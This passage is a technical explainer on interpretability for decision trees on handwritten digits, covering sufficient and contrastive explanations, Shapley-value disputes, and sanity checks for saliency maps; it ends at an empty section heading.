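Nobody can look through 15 million pictures, so Audemard and colleagues summarize the sets. Let $\mathcal{E}(x)$ be the collection of all irreducible sufficient sets for an input $x$. A feature is *necessary* if it is in every set in the collection, and *relevant* if it is in at least one. Its *explanatory importance* is the share of the sets that contain it:

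$$\text{Imp}(i)=\frac{\text{number of sets in }\mathcal{E}(x)\text{ that contain }i}{\text{number of sets in }\mathcal{E}(x)} .$$

The orchid with all four features has the sets $\{x_1,x_4\}$ and $\{x_2,x_3,x_4\}$. Being sympodial ($x_4$) is necessary, with an importance of 1, and the other three features each have an importance of 1/2. The plant with none of the features has no necessary feature, because its sets $\{x_4\}$ and $\{x_1,x_2\}$ don't overlap.

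The median image of a 3 or an 8 has 8 necessary features and about 94 relevant ones. For 4s and 9s, the medians are 9 necessary and 91 relevant. Marking the path highlights every necessary feature, because the path contains at least one irreducible sufficient set and every such set includes all the necessary features. It leaves out most of the relevant ones, since a path of 20 tests can contain at most 20 of the 94.

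Necessary features have a useful property, which Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, prove for yes-or-no features. If we change exactly one necessary feature of an input and nothing else, the prediction always changes. Changing two of them may not have this effect. Their example is a classifier that says yes when

$$(X\wedge Y\wedge Z)\vee(\neg X\wedge\neg Y\wedge Z).$$

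For an input with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ all on, all three are necessary. Turning off either $X$ or $Y$ alone changes the answer from yes to no, but turning off both leaves it at yes. The explanation for the new yes requires $X$ and $Y$ to be off, so it shares only the condition on $Z$ with the original explanation.

The necessary features also limit how different two explanations of the same image can be. If an image has 8 necessary features and its explanations have about 19 features each, any two explanations share at least 8 features and can differ in the other 11 or so.

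A *heat map* of explanatory importance combines all the sets in one picture. Audemard and colleagues show one for an image with 19,115,685 irreducible sufficient sets, 6 necessary features and 94 relevant ones. Blue pixels are on in the image, red pixels are off, and a stronger colour means higher importance. A second picture of the same image shows the necessary features in dark shades and the other relevant features in light ones.

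Unlike a single set, the heat map doesn't depend on the order in which a program tried to remove features, so two correct programs will always draw the same map for the same tree and image. But the computer may never have tested a bright pixel for this image, so the map isn't a record of the path. The map also counts every set equally, however long it is. For the plant with none of the features, $x_4$ has an importance of only 1/3, half that of $x_1$, although $x_4$ is sufficient alone and $x_1$ is not.

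Audemard and colleagues compute the map by translating the problem into a logical formula whose solutions match the sets one to one. A program then counts the solutions without listing them. The median time never exceeded one second on 87 of 90 datasets. The necessary and relevant features are easier to find, taking only polynomial time for trees.

Single trees make it possible to compare a path with its alternatives this thoroughly. Other models are harder to analyze. According to *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025), researchers have shown that identifying relevant features is hard for free binary decision diagrams, which resemble trees whose branches can merge again. *PyXAI* (Audemard, Marquis and colleagues, 2026) lists even finding one irreducible sufficient set as NP-hard for random forests and neural networks.

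### Choosing which set to show

When a prediction has many correct explanations, showing only one can hide information. PyXAI's manual gives an example of a tree trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. The tree has 574 nodes, and the example defendant has 15 irreducible sufficient sets. Only one condition, about a risk score, is in all 15. The set PyXAI returns has four conditions, which merge into three lines about the charge, prior offences and the risk score.

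Race doesn't appear in those lines, but "not African American" is in 4 of the 15 sets and "not Hispanic" is in 7. These counts show that the tree tests for race, which a person who saw only the returned set would have no reason to suspect.

*Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees* (Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, 2023) chooses among sufficient sets according to the user's preferences. In its example, a banker wants to explain a rejected loan without mentioning the client's age, because the client can't change it. The banker gives each feature a weight, and the program returns the sufficient set with the highest total. Every candidate set is faithful in that it guarantees the prediction, so this is more honest than inventing a reason. However, it still lets the person giving the explanation decide what the recipient learns about the model.

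Bounia and colleagues also compared sets chosen with different weights, including random weights and weights from common explanation methods. On two small datasets, the average distances between the groups of preferred sets were at most half a feature, and they conclude that explanations of a tree tend to be close together. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they measure distance as the smallest difference between any set in one group and any set in the other. The distance is therefore zero if the groups share even one set, however different the rest are. For images, the two dissimilar pictures of one MNIST digit are better evidence.

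### What would have to change

Instead of asking why the tree predicted a 3, a reader may ask why it didn't predict an 8. A *contrastive set* answers this question. It is a group of features whose change can alter the prediction, with none of them superfluous. For the orchid with all four features, the contrastive sets are the same lists that every sufficient set has to cover:

$$\{x_4\},\qquad \{x_1,x_2\},\qquad \{x_1,x_3\}.$$

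If the plant were not sympodial but otherwise the same, the tree would no longer classify it as a Cattleya. Removing only the fragrance doesn't change the prediction, but removing both the fragrance and the large flowers does.

These lists are easy to compute because each comes from comparing the input with the path to one leaf of another class. The contrastive sets are the lists that don't contain a shorter list, so there are at most as many of them as there are leaves of other classes.

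A few contrastive sets can still produce an enormous number of sufficient sets, because there are many ways to choose a feature from each one. If 30 contrastive sets have two features each and don't overlap, choosing one feature from each gives $2^{30}$ sufficient sets, or more than a billion.

| | 3 against 8 | 4 against 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contrastive sets, median (maximum) | 62 (107) | 61 (106) |
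| Size of a contrastive set, median (maximum) | 3 (11) | 2 (12) |

A person could look through 62 small sets, and software could show the shortest ones first. Contrastive sets with one feature are exactly the necessary features, so a typical image in these experiments has eight or nine conditions that would each change the prediction if reversed alone. Telling a reader "this would be an 8 if these two pixels had ink" is also more direct than listing 19 conditions. In Piltaver and colleagues' experiments, people made many more mistakes when they had to work out what would change a tree's prediction than when they classified an animal.

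The small sizes also show a weakness in the tree, which can classify a 3 as an 8 because of two pixels when no person would. A contrastive set describes the tree's boundary between the digits correctly, but it may not describe any difference that a person would recognise.

### Dividing the credit among features

A sufficient or contrastive set either includes a feature or leaves it out. Another approach gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the tree's output. Two methods of this kind are common for trees, and only one of them can give a nonzero number to features off the path.

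*Path contributions* are the simpler method. People often name it after Ando Saabas, who published software for it. Every node has a value $V$, the average output for the examples that reach it. At each step along the path from node $n_t$ to node $n_{t+1}$, the feature tested at $n_t$ gets the change in value:

$$C_i=\sum_{t:\ n_t\text{ tests }i}\bigl(V(n_{t+1})-V(n_t)\bigr).$$

The contributions add up to the difference between the final output and the average output at the root. A feature that isn't on the path always gets zero.

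*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $v(S)$ be the tree's average output when we hold the features in $S$ at the input's values and let the others vary. If we reveal the input's features one at a time, each changes this average by some amount, which depends on what we revealed before it. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. With $n$ features, it is

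$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

A digit has 784 pixels, which is too many to go through every order. TreeSHAP, an algorithm by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, uses the tree's structure to get the same result in polynomial time. In its usual form, it handles an unrevealed feature by following both branches and weighting each by the number of training examples that took it.

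We can compute both measures for the orchid with none of the four features. The output is 1 for Cattleya and 0 otherwise, and we assume all 16 kinds of plant are equally common. Five of the 16 are Cattleyas, so the root's value is 5/16. The share of Cattleyas is 1/8 among plants without fragrance and 0 among those that also lack the right number of leaves. The path contribution of $x_1$ is therefore $1/8-5/16=-0.1875$, and that of $x_2$ is $0-1/8=-0.125$.

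For the Shapley value of $x_4$, we need the share of Cattleyas just before we reveal that the plant isn't sympodial, because the share is always 0 afterwards. It is 5/16 if we have revealed nothing else, 1/8 after $x_1$ alone, 1/4 after $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone or both together, and 0 in the remaining cases. Weighting each case by how often it occurs in a random order gives

$$\phi_4=-\left[\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{5}{16}+\tfrac1{12}\left(\tfrac18+\tfrac14+\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac1{12}\cdot\tfrac14\right]=-\tfrac{29}{192}\approx-0.151 .$$

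| Feature | On the path | Path contribution | Shapley value | Explanatory importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, fragrant | yes | −0.188 | −0.109 | 2/3 |
| $x_2$, one or two leaves | yes | −0.125 | −0.026 | 1/3 |
| $x_3$, large flowers | no | 0 | −0.026 | 1/3 |
| $x_4$, sympodial | no | 0 | −0.151 | 1/3 |

Both kinds of credit add up to −5/16, apart from rounding. But the feature with the largest Shapley value is $x_4$, which isn't on the path. A picture coloured by TreeSHAP values can therefore be brightest at a pixel that the computer never tested for that image. Such a picture correctly describes the tree's average behaviour but gives a wrong account of how the tree reached the prediction.

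Path contributions have a different weakness, which is that a feature's credit depends on its position in the tree. This is because calculating them amounts to revealing the features in only one order, the order of the tests.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. They count a feature as relevant if it is in at least one irreducible sufficient set, and hold that a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant. They look at exact Shapley values, so the problem doesn't come from errors in the approximations that software often uses.

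A tree with four black-or-white pixels shows that a path can include an irrelevant pixel. If pixel A is blank, the tree predicts 7. If A has ink, the tree predicts 7 only when B, C and D all have ink, and 1 otherwise. When an image has ink at all four pixels, the path tests all four and the tree predicts 7. The only irreducible sufficient set is $\{B,C,D\}$, because with ink at those three pixels the prediction is 7 whatever A is, so A is irrelevant.

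If all 16 possible images are equally common, the credit for the output "7" is:

| Pixel | Relevant | Path contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | −0.438 | −0.266 |
| B | yes | +0.125 | +0.234 |
| C | yes | +0.250 | +0.234 |
| D | yes | +0.500 | +0.234 |

The irrelevant pixel, A, has the largest Shapley value in magnitude. If the tree required ink at ten pixels instead of three, A would get −0.409 and each of the ten relevant pixels only +0.091. The path contributions also give A a large share, and they give D four times as much as B, although B and D play the same part in the rule and differ only in when the tree tests them.

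In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of features, there are functions for which irrelevant features get higher scores than relevant ones.

One reply is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. In the example, ink at A lowers the share of images that the tree classifies as a 7 from 9/16 to 1/8. The tree predicted 7 in spite of A, and A's negative Shapley value reflects this. Shapley values show what counted against a prediction, which the sufficient set does not.

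*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers this objection by pointing to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to alter a model's prediction. A change that alters the prediction with as few features as possible never involves an irrelevant feature. In our example, blanking B, C or D alone turns the prediction into a 1, and changing A doesn't help. So the largest score goes to the wrong pixel if people use the scores to find which pixels determine the prediction or could overturn it.

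Both sides are right about their own question. The problem arises when someone draws the values as a heat map without their signs and tells the reader that bright pixels are "the reason" for the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Explanatory importance also has this property and would be a reasonable default for a picture of which pixels support a guarantee.

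### Growing the tree again

Path marks also depend on the particular tree, because two trees can give the same prediction for every possible input and still have different paths. The orchid tree has 12 leaves, but we can write the same rule as a tree with five if we test $x_4$ first. A plant that isn't sympodial then goes straight to a leaf. The plant with none of the features now has a path that tests only $x_4$, instead of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the two trees mark entirely different features for it.

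The irreducible sufficient sets drawn from the whole input are the same for both trees, because they depend only on the predictions, which both trees share. The same is true of contrastive sets, necessary features and explanatory importance. This is the best argument for looking beyond the path, which also depends on how a tree arranges its tests.

A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. Researchers can use it to check whether a feature matters in all good trees or just in one. Trees with identical predictions distort this check, because the same rule is counted once for each way of arranging it as a tree.

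As a remedy, McTavish and colleagues propose converting each tree into the shortest possible rule made of conjunctions joined by "or", then comparing the rules. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that this conversion can take exponential time and memory for some trees, and that the method can give the wrong answer about whether two trees are equivalent.

Comparing single trees directly is manageable. Two trees disagree exactly when some input can reach leaves of different classes in the two trees. Two trees with 254 leaves each, about the size of those for 3s and 8s, have at most 64,516 pairs of leaves to check.

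Retraining usually changes the rule as well as its arrangement, and this is especially likely for images because of the near-ties between neighbouring pixels. For example, suppose pixels 406 and 407 divide the images in a node identically except for 20 images. Pixel 406 puts 12 of these on the better side, and pixel 407 puts the other 8 there. For simplicity, suppose the algorithm picks the pixel that puts more of the 20 on the better side, so it tests 406.

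Now we draw a new training set of the same size at random from the old one, allowing repeats. Each image appears once on average, but some repeat and others are left out. Pixel 406's lead over pixel 407 then averages $12-8=4$ images, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. Pixel 407 leads in about 19 percent of such samples, if we split ties evenly. If each of the 12 tests on a path had the same chance of moving to a neighbouring pixel, independently of the others, the whole path would stay the same in only about 8 percent of retrained trees.

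When two pixels tie exactly, scikit-learn can produce different trees even without resampling the data, because it shuffles the features before it searches for the best test. Fixing the random seed prevents this.

Moving a mark by one pixel hardly changes the picture, so the 8 percent figure overstates the problem for a human reader. Changes near the root are more serious because choosing a different pixel there sends different groups of images to every later node, and the algorithm may then choose tests in quite different parts of the image.

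Two trees that are each right on 96 percent of the 3s and 8s give the same prediction for at least 92 percent of the images, but they may mark different pixels, and comparing their accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how far path marks on digits move between retrained trees. It would be easy to measure by growing a hundred trees on resampled data, marking the same image with each, and counting how many marks recur at the same pixel or within one pixel of it.

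Adding up the marks from all hundred trees would give a steadier picture of which parts of the digit this kind of training tends to rely on. However, the picture would no longer be faithful to the tree that made the prediction, since most of the marks would come from trees that weren't used to make it.

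## Testing whether the marks explain the prediction

Bai and colleagues argue for path marks on the grounds that the marks resemble the outlines of the digits. This assumes that marks along an outline show the tree recognising the digit by its outline, but nothing in the tree checks whether two inked pixels belong to the same line.

If the code is right, path marks record the tree's tests correctly, even if they are scattered over the background. Two inferences that a reader draws from the picture do need testing: that the marked pixels decided the prediction, and that they follow the shape of this particular digit.

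### Plausibility in the literature

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but wrong about the model's reasoning, because the judge will rely on it.

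"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" concludes that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human judgment, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. It also concludes that tests shouldn't rely on the correct answers, because an explanation has to work for wrong predictions too.

By this standard, resemblance to an outline measures plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a similar practice for text, in which researchers measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlighted words match the words that people highlighted. In Bai and colleagues' argument, the outline takes the place of the human highlights.

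Jacovi and Goldberg would treat the claim that a decision tree is interpretable by design as something to verify. Anyone can easily check a path by rerunning its tests, but this doesn't support the claim about outlines.

Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that some tests of faithfulness assume two models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning process. On that assumption, a method that explains the two models differently is unfaithful. Path marks would then count as unfaithful, because the two orchid trees make identical predictions through different paths. But those trees do run different tests, so it makes more sense to reject the assumption for trees than to call the marks unfaithful.

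### Convincing maps from untrained networks

The best-known evidence against judging by eye comes from *saliency maps*, which colour each pixel by its estimated importance to a neural network's prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a filter that highlights sudden changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no model or training data, but its output looked strikingly like some of the maps.

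They then ran two checks:

- **Random weights.** They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers and drew the map again. In one version they worked down from the output layer until nothing learned was left, and in another they randomized one layer at a time.
- **Shuffled labels.** They trained a second network of the same design on the same images with the labels shuffled, until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. On new images, such a network can only guess.

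A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot under both checks. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on a large network for colour photographs and on smaller networks for MNIST and pictures of clothing.

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in the pixel on the output | Map changed (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | Map changed (pass) |
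| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative signals removed on the way back through the network | Map hardly changed when weights were random (fail) |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two maps | Map hardly changed when weights were random (fail) |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradient, or an average of gradients, multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs changed, but the picture looked much the same |

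In one example, guided backpropagation gave positive importance to most of a handwritten 0 from MNIST, even when the network had been trained on shuffled labels and so had learned nothing about what a 0 is.

For gradient × input the reason is simple. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$E_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i},$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's value and $S$ is the network's output for the class. The background of an MNIST image has the value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the network has learned. Only the ink can have any colour on the map, which therefore always looks like the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily take such a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

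### Criticism of the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that MNIST is poorly suited to these checks. The digit is the only object in the image, so even a good method might highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. Similar maps would then be weak evidence against the method.

They designed tasks where the correct map should differ between networks. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. In the second task, it also highlighted the object each network was trained to identify. A method can therefore fail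 the original checks because of the task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that a useless method can also pass the check with random weights. The check gives higher scores to methods whose maps change, so random noise gets an excellent score because two maps of noise have nothing in common. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than gradient methods on the check but better when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output.

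They also point out that randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore part of an image, a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after the randomization, so the two maps should be somewhat similar.

The result of a randomization check also depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomization, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 10.9 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. Yona and Greenfeld's results suggest that a failed check also needs careful interpretation, though these criticisms don't make visual inspection a better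 test.

### Shuffling the labels for a tree

Replacing a tree's tests with random ones would automatically change its path marks, so that check is uninformative here. A more useful check is to grow a second tree on MNIST with shuffled labels and mark its path for the same 7. If those marks also looked like an outline, the resemblance couldn't come from anything the first tree had learned about 7s.

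We can expect some resemblance because a pixel that has the same value in every training image can't split a node. Both trees therefore test only pixels that some digit's stroke touches, and never the parts of the border that are always blank.

With shuffled labels, a split can only be good by chance, and a pixel with many different grey levels gives the algorithm more thresholds to try. Such pixels tend to lie at the edges of strokes, because the grey levels there vary most. Many of the marks from a tree that has learned nothing could therefore still fall near the strokes. This is only a prediction, but testing it would take little compute. The tree trained on shuffled labels would probably have longer paths, so a fair comparison would draw the same number of marks from each tree.

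### Holding the marks and scrambling the rest

The simplest test of a highlighted image is to keep the marked pixels at their values, give every other pixel a random grey level, and run the image through the tree again. The prediction must stay the same, because the pixels on a path are always enough to determine it. The result therefore doesn't show whether the explanation is good.

The test is still worth running to check the code for errors that may not be obvious when looking at the marks on a digit. For example, a program might count pixels from 0 in one place and from 1 in another, which would shift every mark by one pixel. Or it might swap rows and columns, so that the mark for pixel 211, at row 8 and column 15, appears at row 15 and column 8.

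To catch such errors, the test has to read the marked positions from the finished picture, not from the list used to draw it. It also needs several random fills for each image, since a wrong set of marks can pass by luck. If each fill had a 50% chance of exposing the error, all ten fills in a test would miss it about once in a thousand tests.

### Changing the marked pixels

A more informative test changes the marked pixels one at a time and counts how often the prediction changes. The result depends heavily on the new value. The earlier 5-by-5 image of a 7 shows this, with each cell giving the prediction after a change to that pixel alone:

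| Marked pixel | Condition | Set to 0 | Set to 128 | Set to 255 | Moved just past its threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 90 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | above 127 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | at most 150 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | at most 30 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All four pixels are necessary, but only the test in the last column identifies all four. Erasing them suggests that two matter, turning them grey suggests that only one does, and filling them with ink points to a different pair than erasing does. In a larger tree that tests a pixel at several thresholds, we would need to try a value in each interval between the thresholds.

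Saliency maps have the same problem. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a network to classify breast MRI scans, then removed image patches in the order ranked by several kinds of map, most important first. They plotted the network's confidence as patches were removed and measured the area under the curve, which should be low if the map is faithful.

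| What replaced the patch | Random order | Gradient attention rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely dark value | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Extremely bright value | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Nothing (network ignores the patch) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The two best methods swap ranks, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error. The larger effect is in the random column, where replacing random patches with extremely dark values lowered confidence almost as quickly as replacing those marked important on a map. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that such values disturb the network by themselves because they make the image so unlike a real scan.

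They prefer to make the network ignore a patch. The equivalent for a tree is to let the pixel take any value, as the algorithm for removing redundant features does.

Comparisons with random pixels are essential for a network but almost meaningless for path marks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a map as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights changes the model's score more than the best trivial control does. The controls are random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges of the image. Changing unmarked pixels never alters a tree's prediction, so a control can have an effect only where it overlaps a mark. Path marks would therefore nearly always beat the controls, even if they formed no recognisable shape.

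The useful result is which marked pixels change the prediction. A pixel that can change it alone is a necessary feature. If a pixel can't, its mark may be redundant, or other pixels may substitute for it.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) illustrates the second case with an election in which a candidate needs one vote out of three. If A and C both vote for the candidate, A's vote is enough to win, but removing it changes nothing because C's remains. The same can happen in a three-pixel version of the earlier "ink" tree. If the tree tests pixel A first, an image with ink at A and C gets a mark only at A. Ink at A is enough to guarantee the prediction "ink", but blanking A doesn't change the prediction because C still has ink. To tell such a mark from a redundant one, we let the unmarked pixels vary along with the pixel being tested and check whether the tree can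 then predict another class.

A weak result on a network is harder to interpret. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf diseases, deleting the most highlighted pixels gave areas of 0.356 and 0.340 for two kinds of map, while deleting pixels at random gave 0.225. Lower is better, so both maps did worse than random deletion. *AgroVisNet* attributes this to the leaf filling most of the frame and carrying evidence all over, so that removing one compact region leaves plenty behind. That may be right, but a map that highlighted the wrong region could give the same numbers. The case for the maps therefore depends on other tests, such as restoring the highlighted pixels first, and those tests favoured the maps.

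### Comparing the marks with the edge of the stroke

To test the claim about outlines, we can compare how many marks fall on the edge of the stroke with how many would fall there even if the marks didn't depend on the model, a number that is easy to underestimate. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) tested sixteen explanation methods on artificial images of T- and L-shaped blocks, where they knew which pixels determined the class. They compared the methods with four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge detectors, random noise and the image itself. Popular methods often failed to do significantly better than the noise or the edge detectors.

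Two comparisons matter most for path marks. The first marks the same number of pixels, chosen at random from all the pixels the tree tests at any node. The second takes the marks from an image of another digit and places them on this image.

A pixel counts as part of the edge if it has ink and touches a blank pixel, or is blank and touches one with ink. In an invented example, an image of a 7 has 150 edge pixels. The tree tests 400 different pixels in all, and 140 of them are on this edge. The image's path has 12 marks, and 6 of them are on the edge.

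If we draw 12 pixels at random from $N$, of which $K$ are on the edge, the chance that exactly $k$ of the 12 land on it is

$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{12-k}}{\binom{N}{12}} .$$

| Pixels drawn from | Share on the edge | Expected out of 12 | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole image (784) | 19% | 2.3 | 1.5% |
| Pixels the tree tests (400) | 35% | 4.2 | 21% |

Six marks on the edge are unremarkable, since about one in five random draws from the pixels the tree tests would put at least as many there. They look like strong evidence when compared with draws from the whole image, but that mostly reflects the fact that the tree doesn't test the blank border.

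Suppose we place the marks from many images of other digits on this 7, and an average of 5 out of 12 land on its edge. That would be only one fewer than with the 7's own marks. Marks from different images always overlap somewhat, because every path through the tree includes the root's pixel.

One image isn't enough to decide this, because the random count varies by about 1.6 in either direction. A better test would use thousands of images and compare how well the marks fit their own digits with how well they fit digits assigned by many random shuffles. If the marks fit their own digits no better, the outline would come from where digits lie in general. If they fit clearly better, the marks would follow the edges of individual digits, though this still wouldn't show that the tree responds to a line as a whole. Repeating the test on retrained trees would show whether the result holds for the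 training method or only for one tree.

A low count would disprove the claim about outlines, but it wouldn't be evidence against the marks. A mark far from the 7's stroke may be there because a 2 has ink at that spot. Clark and colleagues allow for this. Their images have blocks at fixed positions, and a missing T is as informative as a visible L, so they count both places as important. They also note that a model may use only some of the informative pixels and still be right.

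### How well a dozen points trace an outline

If the outline of a 7 runs for about 80 pixels, 12 marks spread evenly along it would be almost 7 pixels apart, a quarter of the width of the image. If only six of them were on the edge, the gaps would average 13 pixels. Even 25 marks, all exactly on the outline, would be about 3 pixels apart. When the marks lie on top of the digit, the reader fills these gaps by looking at the digit.

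An easy way to test how much the marks contribute is to show people the dots without the image and ask them to name the digit. Guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. If people did little better than that, the outline people see in the full picture comes mostly from the handwriting.

In another test, which Jacovi and Goldberg call forward simulation, people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. For digits, this works only on images that the tree gets wrong, because on the others people can predict the output by reading the digit. Bai and colleagues' tree makes plenty of mistakes. If people who see the marks predict these mistakes better than people who see only the image, the marks contain information about the tree.

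Asking people how much they trust the prediction, or whether the picture helps them with a task, would be a less useful test. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with its help because they would trust it at the right times, but the highlights would be unrelated to its reasoning. Bai and colleagues report none of these tests.

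### Three pixels that settle the answer

A correct explanation can also look like nothing recognizable. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) describes a small network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s in black-and-white, 16-by-16-pixel images, with 98.74 percent accuracy on test images. The researchers translated the network exactly into a logical circuit, which let them prove statements about every possible image.

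For one image of a 0, the smallest sufficient set had three white pixels. If those three of the 256 pixels are white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the other 253 are. That covers $2^{253}$ images, or about $10^{76}$. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) uses the same picture to introduce sufficient reasons.

The three white pixels are sufficient for the network to answer 0, which is a far stronger guarantee than an outline of the digit offers. But they don't look like a 0, so a person who judged explanations by their resemblance to the digit would probably reject them. When the three pixels were kept and the rest filled in to look like a 1, the network still answered 0. The reverse test used an image of a 1, whose smallest sufficient set is two white pixels in the centre and black patches on both sides. With those pixels kept and the rest filled in to look like a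 0, the network still answered 1.

They conclude that the network hasn't learned the conceptual difference between a 0 and a 1, only which pixels best separate the training images. The three dots show this because they look wrong. If someone had replaced them with a neat ring of marks, readers would have thought more highly of the network but understood it less well.

Like the guarantees for trees, this one covers many images that never occur. Chockler and Halpern's definition lets the person asking for the explanation exclude them. It also requires the highlighted pixels both to be sufficient for the output and to play a part in causing it. For a tree, the first requirement corresponds roughly to holding the marked pixels fixed, and the second to changing them.

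### The tree and its teacher

All these tests concern the tree. Bai and colleagues' best tree for MNIST learned from LeNet-5, and a reader might hope that the tree's marks also explain the network's answers. When one model is used to explain another, Jacovi and Goldberg call the share of inputs on which the two agree *fidelity*. Bai and colleagues don't report this figure, but the accuracies they report narrow it to a small range.

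The gap between the network's 99.42 percent and the tree's 88.57 percent already showed that they disagree on at least 10.85 percent of the test images. They can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, which gives an upper limit of

$$(100-99.42)+(100-88.57)=12.01\ \text{percent}.$$

The tree's fidelity is therefore between 87.99 and 89.15 percent, so its answer differs from the network's on between 1,085 and 1,201 of the 10,000 images in the standard test set. The tree's path can't explain the network's answer for those images, because it leads to a different answer.

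On the other images, the models agree on the digit but may rely on different pixels. Distillation rewards the tree for matching the network's probabilities, but not for using the same pixels.

We could check this directly by running the earlier tests on the network instead of the tree. If we hold the pixels marked on the tree's path fixed and scramble the rest, the tree must give the same answer, but LeNet-5's answer could change. It probably would, since a dozen fixed pixels among random ones look nothing like a digit. A fairer test would take the other pixels from real images of other digits. If LeNet-5 usually kept its original answer even then, that would be some evidence that the marks explain the network's prediction too.

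## Giving the tree more meaningful things to test

A single pixel has no meaning on its own, and marking, removing or comparing pixels doesn't change that. Another remedy still uses the path as the explanation but has each node test something a person could recognise, such as a bird's red breast or the shape of a road sign.

More meaningful tests need more computation. Anyone can check whether pixel 406 is at most 127, but checking for a red breast takes a neural network or something like it. The path gets shorter or easier to put into words, but it contains the network's answer without the reasons for it, so part of the prediction remains unexplained.

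### Filters instead of pixels

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained *soft decision trees*, whose nodes use the whole image at once. Each node has a *filter*, which is a set of weights with one for every pixel. The node multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

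$$p(x)=\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(w\cdot x+b)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

Here $w$ is the filter, $b$ is a constant, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability moves from 0 to 1. Frosst and Hinton fix the tree's depth in advance and adjust all the weights together, rather than choosing the tests greedily. They penalize nodes that send nearly every image the same way.

A filter has the same layout as the image, so it can be drawn as a picture. The explanation of a prediction consists of the filters on its path and the branch taken at each one. In a small tree for MNIST, one node near the bottom only has to separate 3s from 8s. Its filter checks for ink in the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8, which is a much better reason for a prediction than the grey level of one pixel.

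Suppose, to simplify, that this filter has a weight of 4 at one pixel in each gap and 0 everywhere else, with $b=-4$ and $\beta=1$. Ink counts as 1 and blank as 0. A clear 3 leaves both gaps open and goes right with probability $\sigma(-4)\approx 0.02$, while a clear 8 closes both and goes right with probability $\sigma(4)\approx 0.98$. If only one gap is closed, the probability is 0.5.

The example also shows why a path of filters is harder to read than a path of single-pixel tests. Each single-pixel test sets a condition on one pixel, but a filter tests a weighted sum, so ink in one place can make up for missing ink in another. A real filter has 784 weights, so a path of eight filters has 6,272, and colouring every pixel the path uses would colour the whole image.

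### Which path did the image take?

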